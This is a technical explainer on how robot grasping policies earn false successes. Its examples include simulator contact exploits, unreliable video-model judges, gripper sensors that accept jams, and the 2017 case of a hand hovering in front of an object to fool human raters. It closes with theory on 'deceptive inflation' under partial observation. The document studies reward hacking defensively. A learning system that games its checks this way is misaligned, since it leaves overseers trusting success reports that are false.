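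The same list includes a clear physics error from outside grasping. In work by Cheney and colleagues (2013), simulated creatures sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, which gave them extra energy. A real floor does not add energy this way, and the trick depends on the length of the time step.

*Real-IKEA* (2026) shows that a better simulation can produce a surprising but valid solution. It trained robots to open furniture with simplified handle shapes and with its own detailed ones. With the simplified shapes, the policy learned to pull by friction, which the researchers say fails against real resistance. With the detailed shapes, it learned to thread a finger through the handle and pull. A convex hull would have filled the opening and made that grasp impossible.

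To tell a hooked finger from a grasp that depends on overlap, an engineer can repeat the attempt with a shorter time step, stiffer contacts and more detailed shapes. The hooked finger should still hold, while the grasp that depends on overlap will often fail. An otherwise good grasp may also fail if the policy's timing was tuned to the old settings, so the engineer still needs to look at the forces and the motion.

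### False successes in generated video

Some newer simulators replace contact-force calculations with a video model, a neural network that takes camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the frames that would follow. The model predicts whether closed fingers will keep hold of an object based on what it learned from past recordings. Wan and colleagues call it outcome preservation when a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have. Without it, the video can show a robot lifting an object that it would have dropped in reality. A person or model judging the video may correctly report that it shows a lift but be wrong about what the real robot would have done.

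*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) ran the same policy on a real robot and inside the video model. The comparison covered six two-armed tasks, including one in which the robot grasps and releases objects on command, with 20 real attempts per task. The outcomes agreed in 81% of episodes, and overall success rates differed by less than one percentage point. False successes and false failures must therefore have been nearly equal in number, so roughly one episode in ten succeeded in the video and failed on the robot. These false successes would do more harm in training than in estimating an average success rate.

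The system also includes a learned judge that decides whether a video shows success. It was correct on 87% of real videos and 79% of generated ones. The researchers attribute the eight-point gap to flaws in the generated video. A simple average of the six task scores gives 81% for generated video, which would narrow the gap to about six points. On the grasp-and-release task, the judge was correct on 80% of real videos and 72% of generated ones. These errors are in classifying what the video shows, and they add to any errors from episodes where the generated video shows the wrong outcome.

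A general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B, showed no such drop, scoring 58% on real video and 60% on generated video. But these scores were close to guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On grasp and release it did better than the specialized judge, at 85% and 81%.

Part of the disagreement with the real robot came from missing proprioception. When the researchers added a network that predicted joint angles and finger opening and gave these predictions to the policy, agreement rose from 74% to 81%, although it fell slightly on grasp and release.

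Despite these errors, generated video was useful for training. The researchers mixed the generated rollouts that the judge scored highly with the original demonstrations, and average real-robot success on three tasks rose from 42% to 57%. However, they filtered the rollouts only once, then used imitation learning on the accepted ones. This put much less optimization pressure on the video model and judge than reinforcement learning would, so the result doesn't show that they would remain reliable under repeated training.

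### Measured effects of the remedies

For simulators that calculate forces, the simplest remedy is to limit overlap. *DexGraspNet* (2022), a dataset of simulated grasps, rejected any grasp with more than 1 mm of overlap. The hand also had to stay in contact with the object for 100 steps under gravity from each of six directions. *Dexonomy* (2025) allowed up to 1 cm and tested each grasp against six external forces. It set this limit because severe overlap can prevent the object from moving, which would let the grasp pass the force test.

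A strict limit on overlap can reject good grasps. Abuelsamen notes that recorded human grasps in the GRAB dataset overlap the object by 3.25 mm on average. Overlap can also make a simulated grasp fail. *DextER* (2026), which generates hand poses from language, traced 14.7% of its failures to small rounding errors that pushed the fingers slightly into the object, although the intended contacts were correct.

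An overlap penalty in the reward would discourage the behavior during training. NVIDIA's released code for simulated assembly reduces the reward as overlap approaches 1 mm. Abuelsamen examined 21 methods for turning objects in the hand, and none of them penalizes overlap in the policy's reward. There is no good estimate of how many false grasps a penalty would prevent. If the reward includes this penalty, the final check should use separate code and detailed shapes, because the policy may have learned to satisfy the penalty's simplified measurement.

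Another option is a contact method that prevents overlap, such as incremental potential contact. *GRIP* (2025) found no overlap in grasps simulated with this method, but significant overlap with Isaac Gym.

Shorter time steps reduce how far a finger can travel before the simulator responds. At 1/240 of a second, the finger in the earlier example would move 0.8 mm instead of 1.7 mm, but the overlap that a soft contact permits would stay the same. Abuelsamen describes a test by Erez and colleagues that found the longest time step at which each of several simulators could keep an object in a simulated hand. These limits differed by a factor of 500, from milliseconds to tens of microseconds. In that test, steps that were too long made the hand drop the object, so shortening them can also turn false failures into successes.

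Randomizing friction and mass makes it harder for a policy to rely on one convenient setting. If the friction coefficient $\mu$ varies between 0.4 and 1, the 3-newton squeeze from the earlier example holds the block only when $\mu$ is at least 0.82, so a firmer grip earns more reward on average. The ByteDance team randomized friction, mass, size and shape. It also dropped objects into an upturned hand, which encouraged the fingers to wrap around them. Because the team combined these changes, its account doesn't isolate the effect of randomization.

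Varying mass can also expose fragile policies after training. *PiHand* (2026) tested three types of policy in simulation with objects four times their normal mass. Success fell by 11.7% for the paper's own method, and by 52.8% and 67.2% for the two alternatives, relative to each method's normal rate. More friction made grasping easier for all three. These results come from a single training seed. A large drop also suggests a weak grip but doesn't prove that the policy exploited a simulator error.

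Randomization doesn't remove every difference between simulation and reality. *DeXtreme* (2022) trained a robot hand to turn a cube in randomized simulations. One policy averaged 35 successes in a row in simulation and about 15 on the real hand. The researchers suspected a faulty thumb and errors in estimating the cube's pose, among other causes, so contact physics may explain only part of the gap.

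Replaying a policy in a second simulator can reveal whether it depends on errors in the first. Abuelsamen cites BimanGrasp, a method for generating two-handed grasps, which had a reported success rate of 54% in Isaac Gym. Another team tested the same grasps in MuJoCo and found about half that rate, but they also used lower friction, so the drop can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Keeping friction and mass the same in both simulators would make the comparison clearer.

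*Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from a simulator using PhysX to another simulator, Newton. The test counted a grasp only after both gripper pads touched the handle. A fixed program then lifted the mug, so the test covered how the policy approached the handle and closed the fingers, but not whether it could lift the mug. Anyone using this remedy should check which contact solver each simulator runs. Newton can use MuJoCo's solver, for example, so replaying a MuJoCo policy there may repeat the same errors.

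Hardware trials are the strongest check, because the robot can't exploit simulated physics. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that policies with a clean grasp transferred better to real assembly tasks than ones that exploited simulated contact. Abuelsamen also cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a simulator to match a real robot and compared several versions. The policy from the closest match grasped the object in 8 of 10 real attempts, and the one from the worst match failed all 10.

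## Checking a real grasp with gripper sensors, touch and lift tests

Outside a simulator, a robot has to use readings from its fingers, wrist and cameras to infer whether it has grasped an object, but each of those readings can have other causes.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger gap | Distance between the fingers after closing | Fingers jammed on a bin wall, a pinched edge, two objects | Cards, cables and other thin objects |
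| Motor current | Effort of the motor that closes the fingers | Fingers pressing on each other or on the bin | Fragile objects held lightly |
| Wrist force | Total force on everything beyond the wrist | A hand snagged on the bin | Light objects |
| Fingertip touch | Pressure on the finger pads | Pads pressed against a wall, two objects | Faint contact, or contact beside the pads |
| Weight | Change in wrist force after a lift, with the arm still | The wrong object, if it weighs about the same | Light objects, or ones still leaning on something |
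| Suction pressure | Drop in air pressure inside a suction cup | A cup sealed to the bin floor | Porous or rough objects that leak air |
| Image comparison | Change in the scene after the robot removes or drops an object | An object that rolled by itself, a change in lighting | Small objects that alter few pixels |

The gap between the fingers is usually the easiest thing to check, because many electric grippers already report it. An empty gripper closes fully, so a remaining gap means that something stopped the fingers. The check counts a grasp only if the gap is above a set threshold, so it misses objects thinner than that. A 1 cm threshold would miss a pencil 7 mm thick. A 2 mm threshold would detect the pencil but leave less margin for worn finger pads. Wear can matter quickly. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that finger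 damage cut one policy's performance by 5% within 800 grasps.

Motor current rises whenever the fingers stall, including when they close on each other, so it is weak evidence of a grasp unless the robot also checks the gap between the fingers. A high current threshold can also reject real grasps of delicate objects. In *Just Add Force for Contact-Rich Robot Policies* (2024), the final grip force was 1.1 to 2.3 newtons for objects between 5 and 65 mm wide. A check that required 5 newtons would have rejected all of those grasps.

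A wrist sensor carries the hand as well as the object, and it also registers acceleration. During a vertical lift, it reads

$$F = (m_{\text{hand}} + m_{\text{object}})(g + a),$$

where $a$ is the upward acceleration. Suppose the hand has a mass of 1 kg and the object 50 g. The object adds about 0.5 newtons when the arm is still. An empty hand accelerating upward at 0.5 m/s² adds the same amount, so the robot should either stop before weighing or correct for its own motion. If it knows what one object weighs, this is one of the few checks that can detect two. Touch can't, as Murray, Gupta and Cakmak, in *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, point out in explaining why they looked for another signal.

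A suction cup holds an object because the air outside pushes harder than the air inside. The maximum force is the pressure difference times the area of the cup. A cup 3 cm across with a difference of 50 kilopascals can hold about 35 newtons. The pressure reading is the same when the cup seals against the floor of the bin, so it is weak evidence of a grasp unless the pressure difference lasts through a lift.

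### How three large projects labeled their grasps

These checks let researchers collect training data without a person judging every attempt. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot make 50,567 grasp attempts over 700 hours. After each attempt, the robot raised its hand 20 cm and the program used the gripper's force sensor to label the result. It labeled 6,266 attempts (12%) successful. Random grasping succeeded 8% of the time, and grasping guided by the trained network succeeded 38% of the time. The fingers couldn't close below 37 mm, so the robot couldn't grasp anything thinner.

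Pinto and Gupta gave no error rate for these labels, but they noticed in later tests that an object sometimes slipped out after an apparently successful grasp. The following year, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta wrote in *Supervision via Competition* (2016) that this kind of force check often classified unstable grasps as good.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months on 6 to 14 Google robots. Their program marked a grasp as successful if the gap between the fingers exceeded 1 cm. This check often missed thin objects, so they added a drop test. The robot moved its arm out of view, photographed the bin, tried to drop whatever it was holding, and photographed the bin again. If the two photographs differed, an object had fallen from the hand.

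The drop test supplemented the gap check, so an attempt apparently needed to pass only one of them to count as a success. This catches successful grasps of thin objects that the gap check misses, but it also counts every failure that either check wrongly accepts. If the gap check wrongly accepts 3% of failures and the drop test accepts a different 2%, together they accept 5%. Levine and colleagues did not report how often their labels were wrong.

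Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (*QT-Opt*, 2018) trained a grasping policy by reinforcement learning on 580,000 attempts by seven robots, which took about 800 robot hours. The policy received a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and a penalty of 0.05 for each step. The only success test the paper describes is the image comparison, but *How to Train Your Robot* says the project also used the gripper's position reading.

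A policy can't pass the test by merely shoving objects around the bin, because the first photograph comes after the shoving. For the test to record a false success, something has to change between the photographs, after the policy has finished acting. A ball that is still rolling would cause this, and a light switching off might too. *How to Train Your Robot* reports that ceiling lights turned off automatically at night during some of its data collection, which produced dark images, but it does not report false labels.

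QT-Opt is the only one of the three projects to report an audit of its labels. The final policy made 714 attempts on new objects, and the test rejected 28 of them. Three of those were real grasps, and correcting them raises the success rate from 96.1% to 96.5%. But QT-Opt reports no similar audit of the 686 accepted attempts. If 2% of those were false, that would be about 14 attempts, far more than the three corrected.

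None of the three papers describes a policy learning to exploit its check. This is only limited reassurance, because the one reported audit was a search for missed grasps and could not have found an exploit.

### What robots use now

The finger gap remains in industrial use. Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026), in *Picking Bins Empty*, developed a system at Mercedes-Benz that tries out new places to grip a car part and learns which ones work. After each attempt, it reads the gap to see whether the part slipped out. For each grip point it records the number of attempts $n$ and the fraction that succeeded $\hat p$, then ranks the points by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

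$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

A grip point with a perfect record always scores 1. One with nine successes in ten scores 0.98, below any point the robot has not yet tried. Ties generally go to the point with the most recorded successes.

This method searches for grip points with high scores, so it can also find ones that score well only because the gap check is wrong. If one grip point regularly picked up two tangled parts, the check would count each grasp as a success and the robot would keep using that point. Töper and colleagues report that their system raised the share of parts cleared from the bins from 50.9% to 100%. An empty bin is good evidence that the robot was removing parts, but the bin would also be empty if some had come out in pairs.

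Another current method is to measure force during the lift. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) worked on robots that miss an object and then carry on as if they had it. They suggest that the policy relies too much on the arm's position, which looks much the same after a miss as when the robot is carrying something. Their controller monitors the force reading instead. If the gripper is commanded to hold but the force falls to its no-load level, the controller switches to a separate policy for trying again.

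They trained this retry policy by reinforcement learning on simulated failures, with a lift test as the reward. An attempt earned 1 if the force stayed steadily above the no-load level during the lift, and 0 otherwise. Training then compared several attempts from the same starting point:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

$R_i$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar R$ is the average for the group, and a positive $A_i$ makes the actions in that attempt more likely. Suppose that, out of eight attempts, two are real grasps and one is a finger snagged on the bin that passes the lift test. The average reward is 3/8, so $A_i$ is 0.625 for all three. The check uses the size of the force but ignores its direction, which makes it harder to tell a snag from the weight of a held object.

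There is no sign that such snags dominated. On LIBERO-SUCTION, a set of simulated tasks with a suction gripper, the full method raised task success from 69.2% to 87.6% for one policy and from 85.9% to 92.4% for another. On real tasks, the gains were 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points. These scores measure completed tasks rather than passed lift tests, so a policy that had learned only to snag the bin would not have improved them. However, they don't separate the effect of the retry training from that of the controller. Peng and colleagues set the force threshold by hand for each dataset, so a new gripper or a lighter set of objects would need a new threshold.

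Many other projects now leave the verdict to a neural network that looks at camera images.

### How many accepted attempts can be false

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured which failures a simple body-sensor check misses. In two simulated tasks, a two-armed robot either passed a cube between its hands or inserted a peg into a socket. Both tasks involve more than grasping, but the cube must stay gripped throughout the handover.

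A scripted controller performed the tasks while the simulator varied the friction and shifted the cube by up to 1.5 cm and the peg by up to 0.5 cm. A simple rule based on proprioception flagged some attempts as successes. Bedi kept 500 flagged attempts per task and compared them with the simulator's record of where the object had ended up. In cube transfer, 238 of the 500 (47.6%) were false successes, mostly because the cube was in the wrong place. In peg insertion, 159 (31.8%) were false, all because the peg was not properly seated. These percentages are shares of the flagged attempts, so they don't measure how often the rule flags a failed attempt as a success.

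Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speeds of the arm joints. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and its area in pixels. Bedi tested each detector on 150 attempts that were not used to train it.

| Task | Detector | False successes found | Real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
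| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

The rates for cube transfer correspond to 69 of 71 false successes found with joint data and 70 with the camera. For peg insertion, they correspond to 31 of 48 with joint data and 45 with the camera. Cleaning a training set with the joint-data detector would reduce the share of false insertions from 32% to 17%, but would also discard a fifth of the good ones. Using the camera would reduce the share to 3%.

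Bedi treats the joint-data figures as upper bounds, mainly because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of cube transfer, the average speed reading was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This 0.001 difference separated the two groups fairly well only because readings within each group also varied by about 0.001. If sensor noise raised that variation to 0.01, the difference would be a tenth of the variation and almost useless. The difference was larger in the next 100 steps, 0.2002 against 0.1929, so noise might not erase the signal everywhere.

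The failures were also unusually easy to detect. In cube transfer, they changed the load on the arm, which affected how the joints moved. Bedi calls these ordinary physical failures that a loose check had mislabeled. In peg insertion, the controller was given the peg's true position and steered toward it. When the simulator shifted the peg, the arm's path changed too, and the detector could use that change to predict the outcome. With a learned policy, the path might not change in the same way.

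All the failures came from disturbances to a scripted controller, and no policy was trained to exploit the check. A policy rewarded for passing it could learn to reproduce the joint movements of a real success. The 97% and 65% are therefore weak evidence of how well joint data would expose a policy deliberately trained to fool the same sensor. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed.

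### Lifting, shaking, pulling and probing

A sensor reading is more informative if the robot does something that would break a bad grasp. Lifting the object tests whether the grip can support its weight. In the QT-Opt trials, the policy often picked up a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the attempt, but the toy slipped out as the arm rose further. The drop test correctly recorded a failure. The researchers note that ending attempts at a greater height would have made the feedback more robust.

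Holding the object for longer exposes slow slips, and carrying it adds some jolts. In *Robot Learning of Shifting Objects for Grasping in Cluttered Environments* (2019), the robot checks the gripper force only after lifting the object and moving it above a second bin.

Shaking applies a larger and more predictable load. Pinto and colleagues moved the hand back and forth twice a second, with an amplitude of 25 mm. The peak acceleration of such a motion is

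$$a = A(2\pi f)^2 = 0.025 \times (2\pi \times 2)^2 \approx 3.9 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

or 40% of gravity. On a 0.5 kg object this adds about 2 newtons to the load. The robot could choose among 15 combinations of hand orientation and direction, and a second neural network learned which one was most likely to shake the object loose.

Of about 2,400 grasps that had passed the ordinary check, shaking dislodged about 500, or 21%. In a later experiment, the Baxter robot's other arm tried to snatch the object and succeeded in about 200 of 700 cases. The researchers had reduced the grip force from a maximum of 35 newtons to 7 to give that arm a better chance, so many of these grasps might have held at full force.

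They also used the adversary to train the grasping network. A failed grasp got a target score of 0, and a successful one got

$$y = 1 - \alpha\,p,$$

where $p$ is the adversary's estimated chance of dislodging the object with its best move and $\alpha$ controls how much that counts. A fragile grasp therefore earned less than a firm one, even if both had lifted the object.

| Training | Success at low grip force | Success at full grip force |
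|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The full-force tests also used rubber finger pads and a more thorough search for places to grip. The network trained without an adversary got 16,000 additional ordinary grasps, while the shaking experiment used about 9,000 attempts, so more data doesn't explain the improvement. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts on ten objects, so the difference between 80% and 82% is only two grasps. Training against an adversary lowered success with one object, a hand tool, from 10 out of 10 to 6.

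People can also act as the adversary. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 25 volunteers tried to pull objects away from a simulated Baxter robot. After each successful grasp, the volunteer used a keyboard to apply a force in one of six directions. The robot received a full reward if it kept the object and a reduced one if it did not. Sessions lasted about ten minutes, and each volunteer worked with a single object.

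Policies trained against people grasped significantly better than ones that had trained alone. The difference was largest for the bottle. The policy that trained alone picked it up in 14% of tests and kept hold of it through a random pull in 4%. Policies trained against people picked it up in 64% to 74% of tests and kept hold of it in 40%. Training against people didn't help with an object called the half-nut, because the robot tended to find a firm grip on it anyway. Because the effect varied so much between objects, Duan and colleagues advise caution about the overall comparison.

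People were not clearly better than a simulated adversary. The average results were close, and one volunteer, wanting to help the robot, had stopped using the pulls that worked. A press article from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked, nevertheless concluded that robots learn best from human opponents. It relied on an additional test with all five objects, in which the robot succeeded 52% of the time after training against a person and 28% after training against the simulated adversary. The 52% result came from a single training run against one of the paper's authors.

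The volunteers' sessions also show a weakness of any fixed disturbance test. One person pulled an object outward until the robot learned to resist, then switched to pulling it to the right, and the robot had to learn again. A policy trained against one predictable pull may learn a grasp that is secure only in that direction.

Shaking and snatching are impractical in a crowded bin, where a dropped object can disturb the others. Murray and colleagues instead had a mobile robot lift and pull the object slightly without taking it out of the bin. A learned classifier used wrist-camera images of this test to predict whether the full pick would succeed.

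| Time spent probing | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5 seconds | 72% | 64% |
| 1 second | 81% | 75% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 90% |

Without the probe, the classifier did no better than chance at telling success from failure. The probe's movement shows whether the object follows the fingers and whether a neighboring object comes with it. Murray and colleagues then used the classifier's prediction as a training reward. After 50 rounds of 64 grasps, success on familiar objects rose from 57% to 73%. A grasp counted as a success if the robot removed the target and left everything else in the bin. This measure did not depend on the classifier, so the improvement was real. Probing also let the robot collect 158 labeled picks an hour instead of 82, with 96% of the labels correct.

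### Why multiplying error rates can fail

Requiring an attempt to pass two checks can greatly reduce the number of failed grasps counted as successes. The checks' error rates can be multiplied only if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other no more likely. In that case, if each check wrongly accepts 5% of failed grasps, both will accept only 0.25%, or 2.5 in 1,000.

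Suppose the two checks are finger gap and fingertip touch, and the robot sometimes jams its fingers against the bin wall. The wall holds the fingers apart and presses on the pads, so both checks pass.

| Cause of failure | Failed attempts | Gap check accepts | Touch check accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers jammed on the wall | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Everything else | 960 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
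| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 40.1 |

Each check still has an error rate of 5%, but together they accept 4% of failures, 16 times the predicted rate. The correct calculation uses the chance that the touch check is wrong given that the gap check is already wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{gap wrong}) \times P(\text{touch wrong} \mid \text{gap wrong}) = 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$$

Training can make this worse even when the sensors work exactly as before, because the 4% depended on how the robot used to fail. If the policy starts jamming its fingers in 400 of every 1,000 failed attempts, the pair will accept at least 40% of failures.

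The gap check would work better paired with a second gap reading, taken after the robot has lifted its hand clear of the bin, than with the touch check. Suppose the second reading accepts 50 of the original 1,000 failures, as the touch check does, but only one of them is a jam, because the fingers usually close once they leave the wall. If its other errors are independent of the first reading's, the two readings together accept about 1.5 failures in 1,000, compared with 40 for the gap and touch checks together.

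Two objects in the hand would still pass both gap readings and a touch check. An engineer can find errors that several checks share by staging each known trick on the robot and recording which checks accept it. Adding sensors does not guarantee an improvement. When Bedi added force readings to the joint-data detector, its performance did not measurably change.

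## When the judge sees the grasp through one camera

A person watching a video can spot many failures that a finger or force sensor registers as successes, such as a hand jammed against the wall of a bin. But a single camera doesn't record how far away things are, so a policy trained on a person's or neural network's judgments of its video can learn to fake a grasp.

### The 2017 case

The best-known faked grasp, the hovering hand mentioned earlier, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about training simulated robots from people's judgments instead of a hand-written reward. One robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

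Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives each step of a clip a score, and the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clips determine the predicted chance that the person prefers the first:

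$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip's total is 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 88%. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, while people continue to compare new clips. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips this way took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

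If people mistake a hovering hand for a grasp, the reward model learns to score hovering highly. The method allows for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but this doesn't help when everyone watches from the same angle and makes the same mistake. More comparisons would reinforce the error. The method also tends to select clips that several copies of the reward model score differently, so once they all score hovering highly, it is less likely to show people those clips again.

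In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model received numerical readings from the simulator, while people watched video. If the grasping experiment used the same setup, the reward model may have had enough information to distinguish hovering from grasping. The error would then have come from the people's choices.

To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. The post says that this addressed the problem but gives no measurements, such as how many policies learned to hover, how often people were fooled, or how often the robot really grasped the object before and after the change. A single animation illustrates both the trick and the white lines, so there is no visual comparison either. The case shows that a policy can learn this trick, but not how common the trick is or how well the lines work.

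Neither the conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues nor the longer version with appendices mentions the case, although at least one later account cites the paper for it. None of the paper's robot tasks involves grasping. DeepMind worked with OpenAI on the research, and DeepMind's post *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a different failure. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, a policy playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. Continued feedback can correct that behavior because anyone watching can see the endless rally, but it can't correct a hovering hand that people keep mistaking for a grasp.

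### Why one image can't separate the hand from the object

In the standard model of a camera, a point that is $X$ meters to the side of the camera's axis, $Y$ meters above it and $Z$ meters away appears in the image at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are measured in pixels from the center of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged. Every point on a straight line out from the lens therefore lands on the same pixel.

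Suppose the object is 1.0 m straight ahead of the camera, the hand is 0.7 m straight ahead, and the focal length is 600 pixels. Both appear at the center of the image, although they are 30 cm apart. Now add a second camera 20 cm to the side, pointing in the same direction:

$$u_{\text{object}} = 600 \times \frac{0.2}{1.0} = 120, \qquad u_{\text{hand}} = 600 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 171$$

In the second image, the hand and the object are about 51 pixels apart, which is easy to see.

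A single image can still contain other clues about distance. A hand 10 cm wide spans 60 pixels at 1.0 m and 86 pixels at 0.7 m, so someone who knows how large it should look may notice that it is too close. Shadows help too, but a simple simulated scene may not have any.

Movement is a better clue, because if the hovering hand rises by 10 cm, it moves 86 pixels up the image while the object stays where it was. But this test doesn't work if the policy keeps its hand still, and a clip of one or two seconds may end before any lift. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. For grasping, researchers could also tell raters to prefer a clip only if the object visibly moves with the hand.

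This ambiguity also makes hovering easier to learn than grasping, because the hand's distance from the camera hardly matters for hovering. If the hand looks right anywhere along a 40 cm stretch of the line of sight but can grasp the object in only 2 cm of that stretch, a twentieth of the positions that look right could produce a grasp.

### A theory of evaluators who see only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people train a policy but see only part of what it does. It mentions the 2017 robot hand as an early example of the problem.

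Let $s$ be everything that happens during an attempt, and let the observation function $O(s)$ give what the evaluator sees of it. The true return $G(s)$ measures how good the attempt really was. The evaluator doesn't know $s$, but has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability of each possible attempt $s'$ given what was visible. The return as the evaluator believes it is the average over those possibilities:

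$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

A policy's true performance $J$ and apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}$ are averages over all its attempts. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, the standard training method favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, even if another policy has a higher $J$.

They then separate the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it was, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse. For any policy, the averages of these errors satisfy

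$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another policy if it has higher overestimation error and higher apparent performance. The term doesn't imply intent. A policy shows "overjustification" relative to another if it has lower underestimation error but lower true performance. It gives up some real success to make its work easier to see. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

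Their theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the one that looks best. If neither policy is best by both measures, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true performance is larger. By the equation above, it must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. A higher overestimation error with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

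### A worked grasping example

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. One policy grasps the object in 60% of attempts and visibly misses in the rest. Another policy hovers its hand in front of the object and lines up with it in 95% of attempts. From the camera, a real grasp and a well-placed hover look identical. An evaluator who sees this picture believes with probability $b$ that it shows a grasp.

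The grasping policy has a true performance of 0.60 and an apparent performance of $0.60b$, while the hovering policy has a true performance of 0 and an apparent performance of $0.95b$. If the evaluator is completely trusting ($b = 1$), hovering appears better, at 0.95 to 0.60. The hovering policy's overestimation error is 0.95, compared with 0 for grasping, so it exhibits deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator lowers $b$, but this reduces both scores by the same proportion. Hovering still scores higher unless $b$ is zero, in which case the two policies tie.

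The judge's suspicion can make a difference if the robot can prove that it is holding the object. Suppose a third policy grasps the object and then swings it to the side, where the camera shows it clearly. The swing shakes some objects loose, so this policy succeeds in only 50% of attempts.

| Policy | True performance | Apparent performance, $b = 1$ | Apparent performance, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
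| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Hover | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Grasp and show | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the suspicious evaluator, training favors the policy that shows the object. This is overjustification, because the robot loses 10 percentage points of real success to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. For someone training a robot, this is much better than a policy that never grasps anything. The swing also tests the grip, so weak grasps may account for part of the measured loss.

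The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation and that the evaluator's choices follow the formula for comparing clips, with believed returns in place of the reward model's scores. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the policy with the highest apparent performance. Real training might stop before the robot learns to hover. Real people also don't calculate expected returns, although Lang and colleagues expect this to make the practical problems at least as bad.

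The evaluator's belief also has to depend only on what the video shows, not on which policy produced it. If evaluators knew exactly how a policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, its apparent performance would equal its true performance. In practice, warning people about hovering may help them look for it, but if a hover and a real grasp look identical on camera, the warning will also make them doubt real grasps.

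### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If an engineer knows how an ambiguous picture misleads people, it may be possible to correct the reward. Suppose evaluators see the picture from the example and believe with probability 0.8 that it shows a grasp. If they value the picture at 0.8, their feedback gives one equation:

$$0.8\,G_{\text{grasp}} + 0.2\,G_{\text{hover}} = 0.8$$

The intended values, 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering, satisfy the equation. So do 0.75 for grasping and 1 for hovering, which would teach the robot to hover. No amount of feedback on this picture can determine which pair of values is right. But if evaluators also see a real grasp clearly from the side and value it at 1, the equation gives 0 for hovering.

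Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened, so approval of a hovering hand would count as evidence that the evaluator wants the robot to grasp the object. They prove that the feedback determines the correct values if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations provide enough independent equations, as the two views do here.

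Extra assumptions can make up for some of the missing views. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. The evaluator sees when the hand presses and the horizontal positions of the hand and button, but not their vertical positions. If we assume that rotated and mirrored versions of a scene are equally good, the evaluator's feedback still determines the value of each press. Without this assumption, some ambiguity remains.

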